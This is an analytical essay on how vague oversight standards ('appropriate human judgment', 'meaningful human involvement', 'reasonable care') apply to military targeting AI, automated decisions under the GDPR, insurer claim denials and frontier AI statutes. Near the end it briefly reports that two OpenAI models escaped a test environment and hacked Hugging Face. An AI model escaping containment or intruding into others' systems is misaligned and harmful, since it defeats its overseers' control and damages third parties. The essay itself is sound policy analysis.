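Army leaders hope to go further. According to Probasco, they want firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a single cell of 20 people had to make them all, it would have 72 seconds of staff time for each one (20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000). This is only an illustration, since several units might share the work. The goal sets a specific speed, but "high-quality" is another vague standard.

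### Strike totals in Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. NOTUS noted that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had become part of Maven in late 2024 and reportedly helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. On April 8, the White House put the campaign's total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

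A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. That is the interval between attacks, not the time someone had to review each target. American officials said that much of the target set had been planned for months or years before the war, so reviewers could have spent a day in 2025 on a target that a missile hit in the war's first hour. Many teams can also work at once, so even targets found on the day might each get far more than 86 seconds of review.

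The totals fit this explanation. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate, as one would expect if the military opened with a list it had prepared in advance. Later targets may have had less preparation. Klare reports that after an attack the system can process the damage assessments and produce a new target list within minutes. No published figures separate the targets on the old list from those that staff found during the war, so nobody can work out a review time for either group.

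To measure human review, an investigator would need to know how many targets people approved and rejected, how many people did the work, and how long each of them spent. The rejections would be especially useful, because approvals alone can't show whether a reviewer who approves every suggestion has excellent software or has stopped checking. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust what a machine tells them, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

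Commanders also have a strong reason to accept a quick review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of U.S. Central Command, praised the AI tools for letting leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. A strict reading of "appropriate" would immediately reduce that advantage.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *The New York Times*, citing American officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a military base but was converted to civilian use long before the strike. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show the change.

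Nobody has established what part AI played. In summarizing the assessment, Klare writes that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also writes that AI's role is unclear. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed "human error in wartime". These accounts can all be true. If the map was wrong, both software that relied on it and an officer working from paper would have repeated the error.

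Whatever role AI played, the strike bears on what counts as adequate review. It also complicates the defence that planners had prepared many targets long before the war. Early preparation gives reviewers more time, but the facts can change before the attack. A careful check of the Minab site years earlier might have correctly identified a military base. The site needed to be checked again, against recent images, shortly before the strike. Even a brief check then could have been worth more than days of earlier study. Minutes per target would therefore be a poor measure of "appropriate" judgment, even if the Pentagon published them. One strike can't show whether such errors became more common as targeting sped up.

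### Reported review times for Lavender

The best-known figures for review time come from Israel. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and the main check was reportedly that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

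According to the investigation, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. After that, officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each name. As with the insurance company's sample, the check could estimate the system's error rate but did not catch errors outside the sample. If the same error rate held across 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

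These reports cover one army in one war, and the American directive doesn't bind Israel, so they can't show that the Pentagon lowered its own standard. Showing that would take evidence like the officers' accounts of how long they spent on each target and when the required check changed. Nobody has published either for American forces in Iran.

### Software that is not a weapon

Even if such figures existed, Directive 3000.09 might not apply to them. The directive governs weapon systems, and its 2023 text expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Probasco describes Maven as a decision-support system. Maven suggests a target, a person approves it, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. Since a person selected the target, the weapon doesn't count as autonomous and needs no senior review under the directive.

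Whether the directive requires a design that allows for appropriate human judgment depends on where the software runs. A weapon can find possible targets, show them to an operator and rank those the operator has selected, and still count as semi-autonomous under the directive if the operator decides which to attack. A weapon with these functions built in must be designed to allow for appropriate human judgment. If the same functions run on a separate computer at headquarters, the requirement doesn't clearly apply, even though that computer may influence thousands of attacks rather than only those of one weapon.

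CSIS argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but the definition would need a limit, because maps and spreadsheets also help officers choose targets, and including every such tool would send the three senior officials far more than they could read. A narrower definition could cover software that proposes or ranks particular targets. Even this might miss failures like the one at Minab, where the fault seems to have been in the maps.

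The exclusion for systems that are not weapons was new in 2023, but it probably changed little. The 2012 text also applied only to weapon systems, so it never covered targeting software on a separate computer.

The clause about human judgment is also limited because it covers only the weapon's design, which must *allow* people to exercise judgment. The design can meet this requirement even if an operator with a clear screen, a working stop button and an hour to think approves everything at a glance. Other paragraphs do address conduct, by telling people who use these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

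### "Any lawful use"

For a time, a private company's contract further limited the use of some of this software. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions". Klare reports that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from providing services to the military, and that OpenAI and other companies have taken on its role.

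The dispute was partly about who gets to interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit two uses, so that the department couldn't lift those limits alone. The department's case has an obvious appeal, because elected governments, not software suppliers, usually decide how armies fight. But "any lawful use" permits whatever the law permits at the time, and appropriate human judgment is a requirement of department policy, which the department can rewrite or waive without asking Congress. The same contract may therefore allow new uses of a vendor's model the year after it is signed, with no change to its wording.

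### Which of the four findings fits

Weapons like the Phalanx, which pick targets without approval for each shot, were always allowed. Horowitz's 2025 assurance would be weak evidence by itself, because he helped rewrite the directive and wants the military to adopt more autonomy. The 2012 text is much better evidence, because it defined autonomous weapons, set out how to approve them, and exempted defensive systems of a kind the Navy had already been using for 32 years.

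That finding doesn't automatically apply to an aircraft that searches for targets for hours on one commander's order. The 2012 directive allowed officials to approve such a weapon after a senior review, but no such review is known to have taken place in its first seven years, so we have no early decision that shows how much human judgment they would have required. If they approve one now, nobody will be able to tell from the public record whether they have relaxed the standard or applied it for the first time.

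The number of these decisions may soon rise. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 and that a November memo set October 1, 2027, as its start date. The command's mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Each new type that needs senior review will go to the same three offices, as will each update that makes an approved weapon "substantially" different. The reviewers could keep up by looking less closely or by deciding that fewer updates are substantial, and neither would require changing the text.

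A different standard probably applies to targeting software. In February 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, under which its personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". The principle isn't limited to weapons, so it covers people who use Maven. Showing that the department silently reinterpreted it would require evidence that reviewers had to do more for each target in about 2020 than the department accepted in 2026. The 2,000-person cell can't serve as the baseline, because it worked in a war that began in 2003, long before the principle existed. The pressure for speed and the small staff make silent reinterpretation plausible, but it remains unproven.

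The department has also been slow to spell out what its AI principles mean in practice. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The group that helps to teach the guidelines could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The survey can't prove a breach, because the guidelines are not binding and it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage. But it suggests that many project teams have to work out for themselves what the guidelines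 require.

The Minab strike may have breached the standard. If investigators find that staff skipped a check that existing procedures required, the strike fell below the standard, and there is no need to suppose that the standard's meaning had changed. If staff followed every procedure and the procedures never required a recent image of the site, the harder question would be whether the department had come to accept less checking than it once did.

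### What the Senate proposed

The draft defense bill for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026, would put the directive's phrase into law and broaden its scope. Liang reports that the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which covers what people do as well as how engineers design weapons. According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without such judgment, so it would apply to targeting software that the directive leaves out. A separate provision would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and it does not rely on a qualifier such as "appropriate".

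O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for language to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's text requires systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That phrase is as vague as the standard of appropriate human judgment beside it, and arguably easier to satisfy, since a commander can be responsible for a strike without having looked at it.

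The bill still doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, but it comes closer by listing features that someone can check. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee also wants a central store of reports on failures and near misses. An investigator could use records like these to compare reviews from different years, particularly if the records included the time spent on each target and the suggestions that people rejected.

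Somebody would also need access to them. The families of the dead in Minab are in a weaker position than the ACLU, which could sue over the phone records, or Timothy Carpenter, who could object at his own trial. Congress is better placed to ask, and the Senate bill would require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with lawmakers. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither had become law by October 22, 2026, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final act.

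## Meaningful human involvement in automated decisions

Outsiders have more say over how the vague word "meaningful" is interpreted in European data-protection law than they have over vague wording at the Pentagon. Regulators publish their interpretation, and people who lose a job or a loan can complain to them or go to court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing" when they have legal effects or affect someone "similarly significantly". A company can escape the restriction by putting a person into the process, so it matters how much that person must do for their involvement to count as "meaningful".

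Before the GDPR took effect, regulators said that token human review would not count as meaningful involvement. Because that interpretation is on record, most of the cursory review found since looks more like a breach of the rule than a silent reinterpretation of it.

### Why "solely" needed an interpretation

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the requirement for human involvement to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive generalised it in 1995, and the GDPR has continued it since May 2018. Its Article 22 has three exceptions: a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest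 the decision.

Read literally, "solely" is easy to get around. If an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the company could say that the processing was not the only basis for the decision. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national regulators, rejected that argument in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Under the guidelines, human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and a company can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

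The group revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them on May 25, the day the GDPR began to apply. Guidelines don't bind courts, but like the first-year training manual in the insurance example, they show what the regulators excluded at the start. A company that began rubber-stamping decisions in 2020 can't plausibly claim that there was no guidance against it.

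### What a reviewer needs

Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises the guidelines as calling for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has submitted. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, develops these tests in more detail and adds time as a further test.

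Authority has to exist in practice as well as in a job description. The draft imagines a manager who receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but no one has explained how to change anything in the system.

A competent reviewer can tell when an output is wrong. The Dutch regulator thinks organisations can usually ensure that reviewers are able to do this when the software follows a simple decision tree. With machine learning, the system derives the link between input and output itself, and the reviewer may be unable to follow it.

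Access to the evidence means seeing more than the score. A fraud model might give the wrong score to someone whose address field is empty because their address is protected. A reviewer who can look into the case or phone the person will find out why the field is empty. Someone who sees only a risk score of 0.5, with no explanation of what went into it, has little to review.

The draft states that no single amount of time is right for every decision. It tells organisations to ask how many assessments each person makes in a day and whether there is a daily minimum. The other three tests count for little without enough time, which is the first thing to run short as workloads grow. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator published the final guidance in July 2025.

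### A credit score that settles the loan

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to banks. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as Michalsons sets out, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. In that case, the agency can't defend itself by saying that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

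The evidence that lenders relied "strongly" on the score was that a poor one led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as the law firm TLT reports. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was less clear whether a score could be a "decision", and the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used it. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The regulators had taken the same view in 2017, and Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change it.

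The ruling makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having a bank clerk sign every refusal. If the score nearly always determines the result, the article still applies to the agency that produced the score. The court replaced one vague term with another, since it attached no percentage to "draws strongly". A lender that follows poor scores 99% of the time is surely covered, but one that follows them 70% of the time might not be. But the judgment is public, so if it widened the article, it did so openly.

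### Uber's review team in Krakow

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human review at Uber. Drivers had asked for information about automated decisions, including decisions to deactivate their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber replied that members of its risk team in Krakow investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court held Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop". BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers won.

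On the same day, the court ruled on similar requests from drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. WageIndicator notes that the drivers wanted to know about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys. Across the two cases, the court treated several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for fraud.

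The most useful feature of the Uber ruling may be that the company had to prove its review was real. Companies have a reason to keep records of their reviews if they would lose without them. The drivers could also seek information that the insurance company's claimants couldn't, because the GDPR lets people ask whether an automated decision was made about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". It's less clear that this right would require a company to disclose how many seconds a reviewer spent.

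The largest penalty so far came three years later, in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions and poor information between 2018 and 2022. The case followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had flagged drivers for fraud or low ratings and suspended them, and the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator's summary, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the Dutch regulator's deputy chair said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber told reporters that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, according to a story carried by Euronext. It has appealed and has stopped the practices, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR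 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

If the fine survives the appeal, Uber's conduct was a breach. It began in the year the guidelines became final, so Uber had no looser early practice to point to. But the fine came eight years after the start of the period it covers, and a clear public interpretation of a word doesn't help drivers much in the meantime if the company is following a different one.

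### Britain puts the word into a statute

Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "meaningful" came from the guidance and is now part of the law, but the Act doesn't define it. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains that a new Article 22D lets the government clarify the threshold by regulation. Such a regulation would amend the standard publicly, but a minister could change the threshold without a new Act of Parliament.

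The test itself changed less than the consequences of failing it. Under the old article, a significant decision without meaningful human involvement was unlawful unless an exception applied. Since February 5, 2026, British organisations may make such decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Companies now have less reason to pretend that a person reviews their decisions, but also less reason to pay someone to review them.

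The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out its reading in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
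- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what they did. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. On this reading, the insurance company would have to review each case rather than a random sample.

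The five criteria don't mention how much time a reviewer has. The list isn't exhaustive, and a reviewer with three seconds would probably fail the last criterion, but an organisation working through the list could easily overlook its own workload. The guidance may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that regulations that took effect on May 12, 2026, require the ICO to write that code. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

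### Hiring managers and "red" candidates

The best evidence that people review each decision less thoroughly as volume grows comes from the ICO's work on recruitment. Employers told the regulator that their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that most of these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

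In one case study, the software marks each job candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. Applicants for the same job can therefore get different treatment under the same procedure, and the red candidates, who most need a real review, don't get one.

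The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when applications piled up. This fits the earlier argument about growth fairly well, including the premise about who interprets the word, since the employers were judging their own compliance. But it isn't silent reinterpretation, because British guidance had excluded rubber-stamping for years. When the regulator found the practice, it told employers either to review every candidate properly or to treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards.

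The same findings cast doubt on companies' self-reports. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. Only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO's assessment suggests that this figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Given the ICO's findings on recruitment, it seems at least as likely that many of these businesses count a glance at the output as human involvement.

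### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

European privacy law doesn't normally apply to American insurance claims, but many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

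That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 denials. According to a later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, the advance approval that insurers often require for expensive treatment. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or roughly sixty doctors working full time for two months. The comparison is rough, because prior authorizations may well be harder than the claims in the bulk system. But medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do prior authorizations well.

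Cigna replied that the process let it pay claims quickly and gave medical directors time for more complex reviews. It also said that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used in-network providers. The 300,000 claims were all denials, but Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed in an interview that OPB carried that the system also automatically approved some claims, where the diagnosis matched the treatment on a list.

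Cigna's point about doctors' time is reasonable, but it supports automatic approval, not automatic denial, because the law requires a doctor's review to protect patients from wrong refusals. An insurer could let software approve the easy claims and have doctors read the rest. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records and use their expertise. If state law requires this, a 1.2-second review with the file closed plainly fails, like the bulk approvals in the insurance example. The system seems to have been a fairly simple matching program, so an insurer doesn't need advanced AI to reduce a doctor's review to almost nothing.

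California responded to the spread of such tools with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It bars health insurers from letting AI deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision and consider the patient's clinical history, but the law sets no minimum time for the review. Doctors had already approved Cigna's denials, so the law's effect will depend on whether anyone checks that the doctor read the record.

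### How people respond to a score

More time may not eliminate automation bias. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that just adding a human is not enough, and the Dutch regulator's draft cites research on two reasons why. A 2021 study by Green and Chen found that people are more likely to judge something a risk when they see an algorithm's risk score. The draft links this to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first information received. In Polish employment offices, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment if they were wrong.

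These problems need different remedies. An organisation can reduce anchoring by hiding the score until the reviewer has formed a view, but reducing fear of punishment requires managers to change how they treat mistakes. Longer reviews wouldn't obviously fix either problem. The Dutch regulator's account of the two findings doesn't include the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. An organisation would need that figure to know whether its own review works.

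### Agreeing 99.9% of the time

The rate at which a reviewer agrees with an AI system doesn't show whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Each of the three reviewers in the table handles 100,000 decisions and overrides 100 of them, so all three have the same agreement rate of 99.9%.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions by the system | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left |
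|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an accurate system | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive, with a worse system | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides files at random, with an accurate system | 100 | about 0 | about 100 | about 200 |

The careful reviewer can hardly do better, and a regulator that demanded more disagreement would invite mistakes. The ICO seems to have recognised this in 2019. It said reviewers must "weigh-up" a recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, but Data Protection Report (2019) notes that the warning sign was reviewers who both routinely agree with the outputs and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them.

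In the SCHUFA judgment, the court inferred from near-total agreement between banks' decisions and the score that banks were drawing strongly on it. A lender whose staff studied every file and nearly always reached the same conclusion as the score would produce similar figures, so this reasoning could mistake careful review for reliance on the score. Distinguishing them requires finding out what the reviewer would have decided without the score, or with a wrong one.

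An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors. The Dutch regulator suggests giving reviewers some cases to decide without the algorithm, and mixing in random cases that the algorithm didn't select. A company could also plant files with known errors, but it would have to make sure that none led to a real refusal. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. Waiting for real errors would take too long. If one decision in a thousand is wrong and a reviewer checks 200 files a day, they would need about 500 working days to see 100 errors, and someone else would have to find the ones they missed. Reviewers who know about the test may pay more attention, which is welcome. Someone still has to decide what catch rate is good enough, and neither the Dutch draft nor the British one gives a number.

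On this test, the careful reviewer's involvement is meaningful, because without it the result would have been different in every case where the system was wrong. But at five minutes a file, finding one error takes about 83 hours, and longer as the system improves. Article 22 applies however accurate the system is, so a company in the EU has to keep paying for that work or qualify for one of the article's exceptions. A British company can now stop reviewing every file and say so, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. A person would then look only at disputed files, so anyone who didn't realise that their refusal was a mistake would get no review.

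## Reasonable care and reasonable risk in AI statutes

Courts have interpreted the word "reasonable" for much longer than privacy regulators have interpreted "meaningful". Under the law of negligence, people who cause harm by failing to take reasonable care must pay for it, and judges and juries decide afterwards how much care was enough. Lawmakers in California, New York and Colorado tried to extend this idea to AI by requiring reasonable care or banning unreasonable risk. The governor vetoed the California bill, and New York and Colorado removed the wording before any court had applied it.

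All of this happened in public rather than through silent reinterpretation. But California and New York instead adopted laws that let AI companies write much of their own standard, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company starts interpreting its promises differently.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Someone who skips the precaution is liable if B < PL. If $1,000 of rope would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $5,000 and a reasonable owner buys the rope. If the rope would only halve the risk, the owner should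 compare its price with the $2,500 reduction in expected loss.

Occidental College's *United States v. Carroll Towing* reproduces a passage in which Hand expected the answer to change with the circumstances. A barge is more likely to break loose in a storm, and more dangerous in a crowded harbour where other barges are constantly moving. Hand also counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

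Growth in the use of an AI system is another such circumstance. Suppose a fault in the insurance company's software causes it to wrongly refuse urgent treatment in one decision out of 100,000. Each of these refusals costs the patient $50,000 on average. Independent testing that would find and remove the fault costs $500,000 a year, however many claims the company decides. The company works 250 days a year.

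| Decisions a day | Decisions a year | Wrongful refusals expected from the fault | Expected loss | Does the formula require the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,000 | 0.25 | $12,500 | No |
| 10,000 | 2,500,000 | 25 | $1,250,000 | Yes |

The testing becomes obligatory at about 4,000 decisions a day, even though neither the software nor the law has changed. A hundredfold increase in use multiplies the expected loss by a hundred but doesn't change the burden of a fixed-cost precaution, so the standard gets stricter.

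The cost of human review, by contrast, rises with every file. At $40 an hour, the 288-second review from the earlier example costs $3.20. It corrects four of the five errors in every thousand files, so if each error costs the claimant $2,000, the review prevents an average of $8 in losses per file. Under the formula, the review is therefore worth doing whether the company makes 100 decisions a day or 100,000, and higher volume alone does not justify cutting it to three seconds.

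Good screening software might justify leaving some files unread. At its best, the software in the earlier example left only 50 errors among the 99,000 files that nobody read. Reading those files too would cost $3.20 each and save only about 81 cents each. By leaving them unread, the company could be taking reasonable care while breaking a policy that promises human review of every decision.

The formula is much less helpful when nobody knows the probability. Insurers have long records of shipwrecks, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models. If experts put the chance of a $1 billion disaster anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a million, the expected loss is between $1 million and $1,000. A $100,000 precaution is then either clearly required or a waste of money, depending on whose estimate the court accepts.

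### Radios on the tugs

A court without good numbers can look at what others in the same trade do. This is often fair, because a company can find out in advance how its competitors behave, and a precaution that everyone takes is probably affordable. But the standard can weaken if several AI companies shorten their safety tests to keep up with one another, because each can then point to the others as evidence that short tests are normal.

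Hand had dealt with this argument fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey on the way from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. An evening forecast warned of stronger winds, but the crews of the two tugs missed it because the only radio receivers aboard were their own and didn't work. The tugs' owner hadn't supplied radios, and neither had most of its competitors. Only one company did so routinely.

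Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, still held the tugs liable. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a brief for an economics course, reproduces the key passage. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required." His later formula would have led to the same result, because a working receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and greatly protected the barges.

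Hand didn't need to go as far as he did. He found no settled custom about radios, since some tugs carried them and some didn't, so he could simply say that the careful owners were right and the others "too slack". The case is therefore stronger authority for the claim that a careful minority can raise the standard than that a court will condemn a practice the whole industry shares. Even the narrower claim could matter a good deal for advanced AI, where only a handful of companies build the most capable models and one company's new safeguard could become evidence against the rest.

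A court can correct an industry only when somebody sues, and by then the harm has already happened. Until a court rules, common practice is usually the best guide a company has to what counts as reasonable care.

### California's move to published frameworks

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required AI developers to judge which risks were reasonable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of its successor bill, describes the main duties SB 1047 would have imposed. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and implement "reasonable safeguards", subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an "unreasonable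 risk" of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe happened, but he wanted a law that was based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and could "keep pace with the technology itself". His complaint was mainly about the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. The word "reasonable" was an unlikely target, because a standard that depends on current risks keeps pace better than most.

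A year later he signed SB 53, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as the first state law requiring standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires companies above a revenue threshold to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. The committee's analysis, written while the bill was still changing, called it a "light-touch approach" and noted that it did not "prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans, which remained true of the final Act.

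Under SB 1047, California could have argued in court that a company's safeguards were unreasonable even if they matched its protocol. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show that the company broke its own framework, misled the public, or failed to publish or report something, so a company that promises less in its framework has less to comply with.

The Act is better at making changes visible. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so there should be a dated record if it weakens a promise. But the rule covers changes to the text. If a framework calls for "strong" security and staff gradually accept weaker security as "strong", the company may never modify the framework.

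No enforcement case under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The nearest thing is a watchdog group's allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that the company broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53 also lacks a version of Hand's argument about the tugs, since one company's better safeguards create no duty for its competitors. OpenAI has asked for new requirements that would partly fill this gap. In July 2026, two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company, which had lobbied against the law a year earlier, wanted it to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of new models during training and evaluation.

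The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the same requirements could create a "moat" against smaller developers if California extended them to more companies, but that the protections might be needed anyway. Both of Kimura's points fit the Hand formula. A fixed cost of monitoring is a heavier burden for a small company, but the possible loss is just as large if its model could break into other people's computers.

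### New York's amendments

New York came closer to putting an "unreasonable risk" standard into law. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature would amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, she said that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

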